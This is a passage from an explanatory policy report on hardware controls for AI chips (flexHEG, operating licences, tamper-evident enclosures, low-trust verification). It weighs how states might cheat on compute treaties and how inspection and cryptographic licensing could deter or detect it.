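With a limit of 20 percent, the supporter would deploy the control and the sceptic would not. If the sceptic accepted the supporter's estimate of how likely the state is to try, and changed no other estimate, the total would fall to 18 percent and the sceptic would deploy it too. Accepting any other single estimate from the supporter would leave the total above 20 percent. On these figures, the sceptic's case depends most on the claim that the control provokes an attack, and evidence that states prefer to smuggle chips, rent them or make their own would weaken it most.

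The supporter's case depends less on that claim. Even if the state were twice as likely to try, the supporter's total would only double to 12 percent. The case would be weaker if the added harm were also much larger than 40. At a harm of 80, for example, the limit would be 10 percent, which is below that total.

All these chances apply to the whole life of the control. A 20 percent chance over ten years works out to about 2.2 percent a year, but over four years it is 5.4 percent a year. A government that replaces the control every four years can therefore accept a higher annual risk from each version, as long as the old chips no longer matter much. If two top powers might each break the control independently, the chance for each must stay below about 10.6 percent to keep the total below 20 percent.

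The simple test also assumes that the control delivers its full benefit even if a state eventually breaks it. If a break halfway through the control's life ended the benefit, the loss from the break would rise by 5 units, and the limit would fall from 20 to about 18 percent.

### Would the state gain by breaking it?

Aarne and Petrie's model helps with the estimate of whether a state will try. It compares keeping an agreement with secretly breaking it to win a race for AI. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If *W* is the value of winning the race, *D* the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the violator's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the state has no reason to break the agreement when

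*W* × (1 − *D*) × *q* < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the violator's chance of winning is above 74 percent.

If others detected the violation quickly, the chance of winning might be close to 50 percent, and the expected value of breaking the agreement would be only about 0.68. If secretly breaking the on-chip controls raised that chance to 90 percent, the expected value would be about 1.2, and the state would have a reason to try. A more ambitious state that valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5 would need only a 56 percent chance of winning to have a reason to try.

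Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simplistic. It treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe that harms everyone, although a state would probably prefer defeat. Correcting this would make breaking the agreement somewhat more tempting. The model also starts with an agreement already in place, so it cannot show whether other countries would have been better off without the control.

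Faster detection can deter a break as well as limit the damage from one. If it cut a violating state's chance of winning from 90 to 60 percent, the expected value of breaking the agreement would fall from about 1.2 to 0.8. The state would then have less reason to prepare an attack, even if its laboratory could still defeat every chip.

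## How strong the control must be between treaty partners and against adversaries

Many holders of AI chips have no agreement to keep, so the model of two states deciding whether to keep one doesn't cover them. For example, a smuggler's customer in a country under an export ban will not admit inspectors and loses little if discovered. A treaty partner has promised to let others check its chips and would lose the treaty by cheating, so a weaker control might be enough for it. But the partner most likely to cheat successfully is a top power, and other countries rely on its promise for their security.

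### Three adversarial settings

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that the defences a control needs depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. The table adds examples and suitable protections to O'Gara and colleagues' description of the attackers.

| Setting | How the chip's owner behaves | Example | Protection that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and very much wants to avoid discovery | A cloud company with a tiresome reporting duty | Sound firmware and occasional audits |
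| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but wants to stay hidden | A treaty partner that cheats | Tamper-evident hardware and regular inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends a great deal and does not care who knows | A state that has abandoned a treaty, or never joined one | Hardware that disables itself, with a high cost of attack on every chip |

Domestic regulation does not always belong in the first row. Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic rules as covert adversaries, though they expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees. They also mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. A company with a lot to gain may therefore manage a larger fraud than a regulator expects.

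Petrie and Aarne also put a state bound by a verification treaty in the covert setting, because if it openly refused to comply there would be nothing left to verify. Such a state could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the control. A military data centre full of smuggled chips belongs in the third row even if the government keeps its location secret, because the government would lose little if the site were discovered.

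An owner can also go from treaty partner to open adversary while it holds the same chips. A partner that has hidden its cheating for three years may leave the treaty in the fourth and break the controls openly. If the chips are supposed to stop it even then, engineers have to design them to withstand an open adversary from the start.

### How consent helps the defender

A government that joins a treaty can register its chips, hand over the broken ones and admit inspectors at short notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could also keep a log of when they were on and off, and that inspectors could ask the owner to explain the gaps. This would make it harder to secretly take chips out of service and alter them.

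A state that has to stay hidden also has a harder task than one that attacks openly, because a single failure can expose it, while an open attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases its whole design on this difference. It uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

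If an open attacker has a 2 percent chance of breaking a control each time it tries, it has an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. By the same arithmetic, a covert attacker that runs a forbidden training project for 90 days, with a 2 percent chance of exposure each day, has an 84 percent chance of being caught.

The second calculation assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detecting the project. But the draft concedes that a state could build a replica of the verification equipment, practise on it in secret, and use only the methods that had worked reliably. A method that escaped detection on the first day would probably escape it on the other 89. Consent still helps, but by less than the 84 percent figure suggests.

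### How consent raises the stakes

A country that imposes an export ban continues its own AI work whatever the other side does. Partners in a mutual limit also agree to hold back their own projects, so if one secretly violates the limit, the other falls behind because it kept to the agreement.

The more a state could gain from cheating, the more certain detection has to be to deter it. The firm in the earlier example had so much to lose that a 5 percent chance of discovery deterred it. If a state would gain 4 units from cheating and lose 10 if caught, the chance of detection has to be at least 40 percent. If it would gain 12 units, even certain detection would not deter it, unless other countries acted early enough to take away part of the gain.

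The advantages of inspection and the higher stakes can cancel each other out. In the next table, inspectors catch 80 percent of violations wherever they have access, and their failures are independent of the on-chip control's. The last column shows how many violations the control could miss without exceeding the total that other countries can tolerate.

| Situation | Violations others can tolerate missing | Violations inspectors miss | Violations the control may miss |
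|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling owner, no inspectors | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Treaty partner, same stakes | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Treaty partner, higher stakes | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Treaty partner, higher stakes, inspectors expelled | 1% | 100% | 1% |

If the stakes are the same, inspections allow the control to miss five times as many violations. But if the stakes rise so that other countries can tolerate missing only one violation in a hundred, the control must be as strong against the treaty partner as against the unwilling owner. If the partner then expels the inspectors, the control must be even stronger.

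A leading country also has to be persuaded to sign, and doubts about the control make that harder. Aarne and Petrie treat joining an agreement as the same kind of choice as staying in one. With the figures from their main example, a leader that saw an 80 percent chance of winning an AI race and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would value the race at 1.08 and the agreement at 1. It would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the other side offered enough concessions. If it also saw a 10 percent chance that the control would fail and leave it with nothing, the agreement would be worth only 0.9 to it, which would raise that threshold to 25 percent.

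### How flexHEG would work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposed control that rival states could both rely on. David Dalrymple developed the original idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it that appeared in April 2025.

In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe in the first part of the study, each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. A cheaper version could put several chips in one enclosure with a single processor.

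The processor could prove a fact about a training run without revealing other details. Suppose three chips perform 3, 4 and 5 × 10²⁰ operations for the same model. Each chip's processor attaches a signed receipt to the chip's results. Another processor adds up the operations on the receipts, gets 1.2 × 10²¹, and signs a statement that training the model took fewer than 10²² operations. A treaty partner can check the signature without learning anything more precise about the model. Real training runs need more careful bookkeeping, for example to avoid counting the same work twice.

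Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The circuit could wipe keys or blow fuses, but *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists a more violent option, nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature. A powered circuit could hold back the ignition, so that cutting the power would set it off. The chips would then need power throughout shipping, or they would arrive destroyed.

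Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers could accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong political support. On a $30,000 chip, that is at most $600 for an ordinary product and $6,000 for one that a treaty depends on. A treaty may require a stronger control than an export rule does, but developers might also accept ten times the extra cost they would for an ordinary product.

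### From flawless chips to inspections

The 2024 memo sets a very high standard. It argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure one another that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". The memo claims that if chips met this standard, a treaty would need no central chip registry, location checks or human inspections.

The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They aimed for chips that could resist tampering by states, but were uncertain how secure engineers could make them, and wrote that this would determine where the chips were suitable for use.

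By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues accepted compromises on security in early versions and had concluded that the original vision was probably infeasible at first, both technically and politically. It required almost flawless rules, updates and physical protection, and they found it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before people had used it widely. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry to know where the chips were.

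In the third part of the study, Aarne and Petrie write that a treaty could do without a registry only if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips blocked every violation, and nobody could break the rules with chips outside the system. They think these conditions might be met eventually but are very unlikely to be met when states first seriously rely on the technology.

This is a much weaker standard than the memo's, but no early chip will qualify if prevention has to be nearly perfect. A government can use an imperfect chip in the meantime, as long as its partner keeps letting inspectors in. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough.

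Hardware built into the chip would also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the study appeared, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne's target is large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also consider equipment that engineers could add to existing servers, such as a replacement for the network card.

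### Checking rules or enforcing them

A treaty can use chips to check compliance or to make violations impossible. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking compliance, as long as nobody can alter many devices unnoticed. The enclosure must do more if the chips are meant to prevent violations. It must disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules, because the attacker may no longer care about leaving traces.

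If chips enforce a treaty's limits and one state breaks the controls on its own chips, its rivals' chips stay restricted. If the chips only report what they are doing, a country that catches its partner cheating can restart its own projects at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on checking would probably be more stable, as long as the checks work and the agreed rules address the danger.

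Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe one important exception. If a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded, fast detection would not help, and only enforced rules would offer protection. They did not find this particularly plausible, because with checks in nearly real time the state might have only hours to act. That reasoning is weaker if confirming a violation takes months.

Checking has its own danger because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and, if the agreement collapses, can immediately start the projects it was meant to prevent. Enforced rules would slow the collapse, but not forever, since a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the control.

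A treaty could also combine the two. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government might report some chips as lost and secretly move them to a hidden data centre. If the chips needed operating licences, the issuer could refuse to renew the licences for the missing chips. The state would then have to break the licences to keep using those chips. Its partners could leave most of their own chips unrestricted and still respond quickly.

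### The fear of a backdoor

Besides attacks on the control, a treaty partner has to worry that the other side has built a backdoor into it to spy on the partner's chips or switch them off, as Chinese officials suspected of the H20. A control that no owner can remove would then be especially dangerous, because the owner could not remove the backdoor either.

FlexHEG addresses this mainly through its open-source design. In the version that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe, a chip's owner could compile the published code and compare the result with the firmware the regulator supplies. The chip would send nothing to a regulator without the owner's permission, and it should be able to work in a building with no outside connection.

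Because a published design doesn't show why its designers chose it, Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from rival states go through an existing design together and justify each choice. If nobody can explain why a component is better than the alternatives, it may be there for another reason. Existing open projects, such as the security chip design OpenTitan, could be a starting point for the processor. Enclosures are harder to check because engineers have no comparable way to prove mathematically that they work. Aarne and Petrie think the partners may have to design those together from the start.

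If the partners cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to break the rules, but either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor disagree. The partners could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the equipment might raise its share of the chip's cost from 5 to 10 percent, or from $1,500 to $3,000 at the illustrative price.

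Inspection has to continue at the factory. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, a representative of each major bloc would be on site at all times, and each batch would be tested by a randomly chosen laboratory and sent to a randomly chosen customer. Experts would also test a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, which matters if the attacker needs only one altered device to steal an AI model.

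Owners worry about the power to refuse a licence even when the design contains no secrets. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue a valid licence, so that no one's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed. This protects owners well but makes the control easier to defeat. In the table, five states each hold a signing key, and a thief has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each one.

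| Signatures a licence needs | States that must refuse to stop a chip | Chance that the thief can forge licences |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | All five | 23% |
| Any three of five | Three | 0.1% |
| All five | One | About 1 in 3 million |

If one state's signature were enough to license a chip, an evader could ask a friendly state for a licence. Requiring every state's signature would let one hostile state stop everybody's chips. Three signatures out of five would be a reasonable compromise, although a small group of major powers might each insist on a veto.

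Another safeguard would be a permanent right to run small clusters, with or without a valid licence. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights but consider it too difficult for early versions. It would protect hospitals and universities much better than it would protect a government that wants to develop frontier AI.

### Verification without a chip both sides trust

Joint inspection may still miss a backdoor in the silicon. The low-trust draft mentions researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the alteration was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The draft adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

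The draft therefore puts the checks outside the AI chips instead of relying on processors that both sides trust. Each side brings its own computers to check the other's results, rather than sharing a jointly verified data centre as in Harack and colleagues' scheme.

The system would work in four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They send the other country only hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The owner keeps the data.
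2. The other country later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into an isolated room of computers inside the data centre.
3. Each side's own small computer checks the data against the hashes and has AI chips repeat the work. It does not tell those chips what result the owner claimed, so a corrupted chip cannot simply copy the answer.
4. If the two sides' computers agree, a short result leaves the building. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the partners investigate.

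Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as optical splitters, which use two strands of fused glass to divide a beam of light. Inspectors can check in a laboratory that these parts contain no electronics. Under the draft's targets, the system would cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the system yet, and the draft invites experts to find mistakes in it.

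The system does not need tamper-proof AI chips, but the monitored party must consent to continuous surveillance of its site by cameras, sensors and perhaps guards. This surveillance is needed because, according to the draft, tamper protection against the most capable states is unlikely to be solved soon, if ever. A smuggler would never accept these conditions. A treaty partner might, but the taps would reveal nothing about a data centre it had kept secret.

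The partners would also have to tell cheating from ordinary faults. Petrie and Aarne report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. If even one in a hundred caused a mismatch in the records, the partners would have to explain a suspicious event roughly every two days. The draft recommends that they test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how much extra information the owner must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

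A state could end the arrangement by expelling the guards. Its partners would know immediately, but nothing would then restrict its chips unless they also carried operating licences. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, the state could finish a forbidden training run in 90 days without licences, or in about 190 if its technicians had to break them first. The extra 100 days would help the other countries only if they could lift the licences on their own chips in less time than that.
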